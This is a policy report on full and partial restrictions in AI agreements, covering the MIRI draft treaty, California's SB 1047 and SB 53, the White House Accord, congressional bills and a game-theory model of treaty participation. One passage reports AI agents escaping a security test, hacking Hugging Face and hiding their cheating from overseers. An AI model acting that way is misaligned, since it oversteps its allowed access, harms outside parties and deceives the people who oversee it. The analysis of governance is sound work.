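# Partial and full restrictions in agreements on dangerous AI capabilities

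## What separates a partial restriction from a full one?

In agreements on dangerous AI capabilities, governments, companies or both accept limits on the AI models they build or on what they do with them. A full restriction bars every party from developing or holding a given capability. A partial restriction lets parties develop or hold the capability but limits its use, its testing, access to it or the pace of its development.

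The most important parties are the developers, the few companies and states that build, or could build, the most capable models. Companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability so far) in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The five American developers with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 that range from the equivalent of 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The leading Chinese labs have fewer resources, though Epoch AI (2026) counts them as globally competitive. In March 2026 the top American model led by only 2.7%, as Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index*. Governments, above all those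 of the United States and China, also matter because they have authority over these companies and could build such models themselves.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause catastrophic harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, cites a list that includes cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself).

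The point at which a model becomes able to help someone engineer a pathogen is open to dispute. General-purpose models can already write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of an international expert assessment. How much this adds to real-world risk remains uncertain, because making such a weapon also takes practical work that a model cannot do. Still, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, when tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Answering questions about biology falls well short of guiding a non-expert through making a weapon. Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues relay,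 says that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

### What exclusion means

An agreement excludes a developer when it bars that developer from building or holding a capability, whether or not others may keep it. An excluded company cannot train or sell the product its investors paid for. A rule can exclude a company without naming it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers, so a rule that binds the providers could also exclude them. An excluded state gives up something it might want for its defence or its economy, and must trust inspectors or its own spies to confirm that rivals have given it up too.

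A party that loses a capability has a large stake in who else keeps it. The 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets a few recognised nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and denies them to every other member. Some AI proposals would instead give the capability to a joint institution. Bilge's draft treaty, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues review, sets limits on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Only an international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Between those limits, no company or state could develop models alone, but the capability would still be developed.

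### Stages of restriction

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts arms control measures by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Nonproliferation regimes such as the NPT apply earliest and try to prevent access to the underlying technology. Bans on land mines and cluster munitions allow access to the technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties allow production but cap the quantity. For example, the 1991 START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each. Rules on use in war apply last and do not restrict the weapons a state may hold.

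A full restriction on an AI capability falls in the same category as bans on development and production, and it usually relies on controlling the underlying technology, mainly chips. The four partial limits are harder to classify this way.

A use limit, which forbids particular applications of a model, corresponds directly to the rules on use in weapons treaties. An access limit governs who may use a model or hold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It resembles nonproliferation, but it generally concerns the finished product, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without building anything. A pace limit, such as a waiting period or a cap on training compute, comes closest to a limit on quantity. Counting models the way START counted warheads would achieve little, because copying a model takes almost no effort, so the parties have to count calculations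 or months. An evaluation commitment, a promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities and to act in a stated way on the result, adds a step between development and use. Weapons treaties seldom need this step, because states know what a weapon such as a land mine does before they make it.

For the model that could help engineer a pathogen, the rules would come out roughly as follows.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the developer may still do |
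|---|---|---|
| Full restriction | Train no model with this capability, and delete or disable any that has it | Build models that lack it |
| Use limit | Forbid customers to use the model for making pathogens, and block requests for such help | Train, keep and sell the model, for vaccine research among other things |
| Evaluation commitment | Test the model for this capability, and take the promised step if it turns up, such as withholding release until safeguards work | Build the model, and release it once the stated conditions hold |
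| Access limit | Open the capability only to approved users, such as vetted laboratories, and guard the weights against publication and theft | Hold the full capability and serve those users |
| Pace limit | Wait a fixed period, or stay under a compute cap, before training a stronger model | Keep the present model, and go further when the period ends or the cap rises |

The full restriction is the hardest of these to write. Unlike an evaluation commitment, which can wait until there is a model to test, a ban on developing a capability has to stop the training run before anyone knows for certain what the model will be able to do. Drafters of bans therefore look for something they can measure in advance.

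### A full restriction in detail: the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, published it in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other states would join. No party may develop artificial superintelligence or allow anyone in its territory to do so. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody has to prove intent, because the draft treats any unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

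Those limits are amounts of training compute. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to regulate by capability, but chose compute as an available proxy. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand, hand over its code for review and give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, can halt the run if the model starts to look worrying. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, many of which already exceed the main limit.

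These figures are low. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit calculations and chips that are busy half the time, which gives each H100 about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI would pass 10²⁴ in about ten minutes, if they could all work on one run. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models were above 10²⁵ as of 2025. The prohibition would therefore have covered models that companies were already selling. Scher and colleagues defend this as caution, arguing that nobody knows at what scale danger begins and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

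A compute threshold alone does not make a restriction full. Crossing MIRI's threshold is a breach of the treaty, while crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act places a model in the category of "systemic risk", which gives its developer added duties.

The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea" but consider unavoidable here because better algorithms make a compute cap less effective over time. On the historical trend they cite, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵/3ᵗ after *t* years, falling below the 10²⁴ limit in a little over two years. A single invention can also sharply reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold by one estimate.

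The restrictions cover training methods that would greatly raise general capability or cut its cost, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in chip design and fabrication. Some of this work could continue under monitoring, but the rest would be illegal to conduct, fund, publish or teach. Phrases such as "significantly increase model capabilities" leave much open to interpretation, and the draft lets the Coalition Technical Body interpret them, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

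The draft would leave much AI activity legal. People could keep using existing models, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. The draft encourages research on applications such as drug discovery, materials science and medical diagnosis, and the technical body could approve training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement.

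These permissions mean that the draft, though a full restriction on superintelligence, is not a full restriction on help with pathogens. A model that already has that capability could stay in service, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. A small specialised biology model might fall below 10²² FLOP and need no approval. The technical body could catch some cases by testing monitored models for dangerous skills and inspecting their training data, but a full ban on pathogen assistance would need a different agreement that covered existing models and small ones.

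The freedom to run existing models also rests on a judgement that is less certain now than when it was made. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think that running existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that if models became able to automate such research, the agreement would have to control their operation as well as their training. Since then OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured by spending, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Spending does not show how much of the research the agents can do alone, but a treaty signed now would have to address the question.

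The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it: years of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The treaty text does not make any of these conditions binding. Critics complain that the draft lacks an exit plan. One commenter under *New report*, a post about the draft on the forum LessWrong, answered that the draft creates a governing body with the power to change the rules. That is true, but the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep the halt in place even if the other wanted to end it. A state can leave on twelve months' notice, during which it must surrender or disable its large chip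 clusters. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once and outlines a series of smaller steps towards it.

### Narrow, weak or joined by few

People call an agreement "partial" when it covers only a narrow range of things, demands little of its members, or has few members.

The ban on permanently blinding lasers is a full restriction with a narrow scope. It prohibits those lasers entirely but allows armies to use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. In the CNAS edition of their study, Scharre and Lamberth attribute part of the ban's success to its narrow scope. An agreement that banned everyone from building a model able to help engineer a pathogen, but did not cover cyberattacks at all, would also be a full restriction with a narrow scope.

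An agreement is weak when it lacks depth, meaning that it demands little. Suppose every leading developer promised to test whether its models provide help with pathogens, and then to decide for itself what to do about the results. Even with the widest scope and membership, the promise would leave each company free to release its model. The limits on use, evaluation, access and pace are partial in this sense, although any one of them can be demanding on its own terms. A rule that only three vetted laboratories may use a model restricts its developer far more than a rule against selling it to known terrorists.

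Participation, or how many of the relevant parties join, is also separate, though a change in membership can change what the members can agree on. Counting members can be misleading. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, observes that a ban can hardly count as successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. If every country except the United States and China joined a treaty forbidding pathogen-capable models, the treaty would have nearly universal membership but would bind almost none of the companies able to build such models.

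## Why do developers resist full restrictions, and what have they accepted instead?

The leading American developers have agreed to publish safety plans, to let outsiders check their work and, in some cases, to develop new models more slowly, but they have not signed anything that bans a capability outright. In 2024, much of the opposition to binding rules came from the companies. By September 2026, some of them were asking for such rules, and the main opposition came from President Donald Trump and Republican leaders in Congress.

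### Reasons for resisting

Developers have very large sums at stake. In September 2026 a leaked share prospectus showed Anthropic aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. These valuations presumably depend on models stronger than today's. The MIRI draft treaty would let companies keep their existing models but remove much of the growth that investors expect. Markets reacted even to milder proposals. AI shares fell worldwide in September after several company heads called for slower development, according to a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

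Companies have nevertheless accepted some losses. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its training. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, that had not met its safety standards, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. OpenAI chose both restraints itself and could end them at any time. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a legal ban on superintelligence, argues that the heads of a few companies should not be writing their own rules.

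Another common reason is that a rival state would carry on. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it impossible to slow AI because autocracies would continue if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. In September Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, arguing that "we'll lose the race to China", according to The Standard's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*. This is a serious argument against a halt by the United States alone, because the American lead is small and Chinese labs could catch up quickly.

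The fear of falling behind is a much weaker argument against a halt that also binds China, which is what the MIRI draft proposes. Sanders makes this reply in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. It is harder to say whether China would agree and whether each side could verify the other's compliance. Trump has shown little interest in finding out. On 29 September he said of cooperation with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?", as quoted in Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Trump's reasoning rules out a deal while the United States is ahead, and Johnson's rules out slowing down for fear of falling behind, so together they rule out an agreement at any time.

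Delaying AI also means that some people will die whom it could have saved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. Even if advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would on average save more people now alive than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

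The MIRI draft cites a 10% chance of extinction as the estimate of some less pessimistic experts. A halt that removed all of that risk would justify about 13 years of delay if AI would have prevented all deaths in that time, or about 40 years if it would have prevented only a third. For a two-year pause, cutting the risk by 1.5 percentage points would be enough in either case. The loss of benefits is therefore a weak objection to a short pause that meaningfully reduces the risk, but a stronger one to a halt lasting several decades. The draft's allowance for medical research reduces the loss.

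Developers also doubt that others would comply. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a company could pause alone but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Each would also gain by breaking a promise to stop, so something outside the game, such as a law with penalties, has to change the payoffs.

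The labs' position may be easier than that. A company that expects an unrestrained race to end in catastrophe would rather stop than win, provided it knew the others would stop too. It needs reliable information about its rivals more than it needs the threat of punishment. Either way, doubt about whether rivals will stop is a reason to want a rule that binds everyone. OpenAI came close to saying so in June, when it argued that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

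Many developers also believe that they can build advanced AI safely. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way, in which the company builds carefully and gets AI companies to compete on safety. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers need to study. Today's models do show them, and he thinks an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI responds that no developer using present methods could be careful enough to build advanced AI safely.

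Some people inside the companies share much of that fear. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, wrote in September that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned over the issue. The Hugging Face breach is evidence against trusting existing controls. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents escaped and tried to hide their cheating, while acknowledging to one another that it broke their instructions. But Amodei cites the same incident as a reason to slow down and study such behaviour. He and MIRI disagree about whether lessons from today's models will apply to far more capable ones, and experiments on today's models cannot fully settle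 that.

### How California's law became narrower

Companies resisted SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. The bill was a partial restriction, but it would have forbidden developers to release any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage or mass casualties from a biological weapon.

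OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes. In August 2024 legislators dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed a criminal penalty for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

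Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report to write a second bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It uses the same compute threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write one, follow it and publish it |
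| Dangerous models | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release; publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Keep the means to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Hire an independent auditor every year | No such duty; disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
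| Employees who report dangers | Do not punish or silence them | Do not punish or silence them |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | No such duty |

SB 53 kept most of the disclosure duties and dropped those that could have stopped a release or a training run. A developer must follow its published safety plan but decides for itself what the plan permits. The maximum fines are also lower. In exchange, California got a law that the governor would sign and Anthropic publicly endorsed. OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

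Some of the dropped material has since begun to return. In September 2026 Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. OpenAI declared its support around the time the governor's office announced the signing, according to The Korea Times.

### Amodei's ranking of international deals

Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down by 12 September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons are the Hugging Face breach and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. The essay proposes that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have, but it does not propose a halt. Anthropic would start by giving such evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from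 their governments. Finally, the democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Amodei ranks four possible deals with those states by difficulty, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* sets out.

1. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or letting users do so.
2. A harder deal would require tests before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly run by a global standards body.
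3. Harder still would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves.
4. The hardest would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

The first deal is a use limit, the second is an evaluation commitment, and the other two are pace limits. None permanently bans a capability. The deals are ordered roughly by how much each government would have to give up. Neither the United States nor China gains much from letting strangers make pathogens, but both might gain a lot from faster research.

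Amodei argues that even the speed limit would do little strategic harm, because progress would still be fairly fast. He compares it with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is only partly convincing. A country with fewer missiles could still retaliate, but nobody knows whether a country with the second-best AI would be similarly secure. So far diplomacy has not reached even the first item on the list. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

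Altman welcomed the essay but said pacing does not mean stopping. He wanted progress to be slower than it could be and accepted that safety measures have significant costs. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Nautilus reports, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to Mint.

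Smaller developers had their own reason to worry about an agreement among the leading labs. Competition law may forbid rival companies from agreeing to slow down, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied in the Los Angeles Times that a few powerful labs from one country would then set the limits for everybody. Such an agreement could also protect those labs' lead over smaller companies. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation before addressing safety.

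The White House rejected restrictions most firmly. On 14 September, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He also said that existing law already gave the government adequate tools.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The signatories include the five American developers with the most computing power. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6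 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Each company undertakes to do four things:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work
- have an independent external auditor assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

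The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says that turning the four steps into law may make sense later. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the agreement has no penalties or means of enforcement, and that it does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

Critics thought the accord was too loose to bind anyone. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said it lets companies define safety on their own terms. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, pointed out that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. The psychologist Gary Marcus observed that it omits the slowdown several signers had requested two weeks earlier. All three comments appear in Nautilus. The accord is also not a full evaluation commitment, because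 no company promises a particular response, such as withholding a model, when an auditor finds a danger. Anthropic had already offered outside evaluators more access than the accord requires, and OpenAI had withheld Astra 6.1 the day before the accord.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defended the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu reports. The range of participants counts in its favor, since Huang and Zuckerberg had doubted the danger but signed up to the same controls as Amodei. Getting their agreement, however, meant requiring little of anyone. In November OpenAI and Anthropic also joined the Paris Call, another voluntary pledge.

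### Bills that Congress did not pass

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a law that would have made some of these controls compulsory. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to issue enforceable technical standards. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

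Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*). Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for independent judges, wanted a federal law to deal with the growing variety of state laws, and mentioned the race with China. Because the Senate never voted, the episode does not show whether a majority opposed the bill.

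Warner had already lowered his aims, telling Reuters in mid-September that a set of safety protocols was all Congress could get done in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. A narrower proposal by Senator John Kennedy failed on 16 September. It would have required every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control. Rand Paul, a Republican like Kennedy, blocked it because he feared that so broad a requirement would cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

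Cruz was meanwhile negotiating his own bill with the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In the version Ya Libnan describes, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators were also discussing giving the courts a role when the government wanted to block an unsafe model, and limiting states' power to enforce their own AI laws. Warner thought the draft relied too heavily on reports after an incident. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

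None of these proposals would have banned a capability, so their opponents were resisting partial limits. The opposition came from senators and from a president who had promised never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI, by contrast, had said it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Such support is hard to judge, because a company risks little by endorsing a law that the president seems unlikely to sign. Republicans did not all agree either. Senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory national-security tests before companies release their models.

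### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a full restriction in the same month. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind, with penalties of dissolution for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

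In addition to this ban, the bill would pause all development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons or to build new AI in place of humans, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

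Unlike the MIRI draft, the summary gives no compute threshold, so a developer would have to guess before training whether a model will match human performance. Some models already on sale arguably do so across many tasks. The pause only postpones this problem, because the new department would still have to decide which models meet that standard. The ban would also bind only those subject to American law. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but until such agreements exist, the objection about China fully applies to the ban.

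The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on self-improving AI as a priority for the next Congress.

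## When does a weak agreement that all join beat a strict one that few join?

The White House Accord commits its signatories to little, and all the leading American developers signed it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require far more, but only of developers under American law. Many political scientists think negotiators must choose between these two kinds of agreement, because every added demand drives some parties away. They call this the trade-off between depth and participation, or between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" agreements.

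Chatham House, a London research institute, warns that the United Nations could end up with a shallow agreement on AI. The UN works by consensus, so the least willing state can limit what everyone agrees to. Critics made the same complaint about the UN's Global Digital Compact. Scher and colleagues would rather start with a small group led by the United States and China, and argue that limiting the number of parties keeps an agreement flexible.

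Whether the weak or the strict agreement removes more danger depends mostly on how much a party gains by staying out and how much of the danger comes from the parties that would accept strict terms.

### Why a modest target can achieve more

Economists developed the theory for environmental treaties, which no authority can force a country to join. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, shows that countries often do better by choosing the best target they will all accept than by negotiating a stricter treaty among a few. His result relies on a somewhat weaker standard of rationality than economists normally use.

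*Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) uses the standard definition of a stable agreement, which is that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first used this test in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). Ambitious treaties do badly on this test because the gain from staying out rises sharply as more countries join.

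An example with invented numbers shows how this works. It is the simplest version of one of Finus's cases, with developers in place of countries. Suppose ten identical developers can each restrain their AI work, perhaps by delaying models or spending more on safety. Let *q* be one developer's restraint and *Q* the total for all ten. Each developer gains *Q*, because any developer's restraint makes all ten safer, and loses *q*²/2 from its own restraint.

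A developer acting alone gains 1 from each extra unit of its own restraint. At level *q*, it loses *q* from the next unit, so it stops at *q* = 1. With no agreement, *Q* is therefore 10.

Now let *n* developers sign an agreement. An extra unit of restraint by one member is worth 1 to each member, or *n* to the group. A fully ambitious agreement counts the whole of this joint gain and sets *q* = *n*. A modest agreement counts only a share of it, α, and sets *q* = α*n*. Outsiders still choose *q* = 1. A member then compares two payoffs:

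- Staying: α*n*² + (10 − *n*) − α²*n*²/2
- Leaving: α(*n* − 1)² + (10 − *n* + 1) − 1/2

If it stays, the *n* members each supply α*n*, the outsiders supply 1 each, and the member pays for its own α*n*. If it leaves, it supplies only 1, and the remaining members reduce their restraint to α(*n* − 1) because the group is now smaller. Subtracting one payoff from the other and using *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1, staying is at least as good when α(2*n* − 1) − α²*n*²/2 − 1/2 ≥ 0. Multiplying by −2 gives the condition for staying in:

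α²*n*² − 2α(2*n* − 1) + 1 ≤ 0

At α = 1 this becomes (*n* − 1)(*n* − 3) ≤ 0, so at most three developers stay. They restrain themselves by 3 units each, and *Q* is 9 + 7 = 16. A fourth developer would earn 14 inside the agreement and 15.5 outside. All ten stay if 100α² − 38α + 1 ≤ 0, so α can be as high as about 0.35. At that level, each restrains itself by 3.5 units, and *Q* is 35.

| Agreement | Share α | Members | Restraint per member | Total *Q* | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
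|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| Strict | 1 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Intermediate | 0.65 | 5 | 3.25 | 21.25 | 16.0 | 20.75 |
| Modest | 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 | – |
| Ideal, but unstable | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

The modest agreement's total is more than double the strict one's, but only about a third of the ideal. *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) reaches the same general conclusion that modest targets can make treaties larger and more successful, but never as good as the ideal.

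A member of the modest agreement does slightly more than a member of the strict one. The target is modest only compared with what ten developers could gain by cooperating fully. Once all ten have joined, *Q* equals 100α, so weakening the terms further only reduces it. Below α = 0.16, the universal agreement does worse than the strict agreement of three, and at α = 0.1 its members promise only what they would have done anyway. The White House Accord may be close to that lower limit for Anthropic, which had already offered more.

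The outcome also depends on whether a strict agreement already exists. If one with three members does, outsiders get 15.5 and will join a looser agreement only if they would get more. They would get about 13.6 in an agreement of four and about 16 in an agreement of five, so two outsiders would have to join together. Finus proves that outsiders join a loosened agreement only when total emissions fall, and that everyone then gains. But if no agreement exists yet, which is closer to the situation with AI, he cannot rule out that countries settle for a modest deal that does less good than a strict one would.

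### What might hold a strict agreement together

In this model, a developer that leaves loses out only because the others relax their terms a little. A stronger penalty could support stricter terms. Treaties commonly create one with a clause that they take effect only when enough parties have ratified them. If all ten developers had to sign, one that refused would get 9.5 instead of 50. But it could reasonably doubt the threat, because the others might go ahead without it. Nine developers that kept to the ambitious terms would earn 41.5 each, more than the 9.5 they would get by giving up, and the one that refused would earn 81.5.

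Members could also receive something that outsiders cannot have. To keep all ten developers in at α = 1, membership would need to give each one a private benefit of 31.5, the gap between 81.5 and 50. The MIRI draft takes a similar approach, under which members would refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. Finus doubts that such links work well in large treaties, because most reported examples involve only two parties and it is hard to shut countries out of trade. Chips may be easier to withhold than most goods, since few companies can make the best ones.

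The calculation also assumes that members keep their word. Spycher and Winkler (2020), in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements*, object that doing so is not in each member's own interest. A member that secretly drops from *q* to 1 gains (*q* − 1)²/2. In the example, that gain is 2 under the strict agreement and about 3.1 under the modest one, so members gain more by breaking the agreement that more developers would join. Spycher and Winkler show that a market in emission permits, with refunds, could make compliance worthwhile for each member, and an AI agreement would need an equivalent mechanism.

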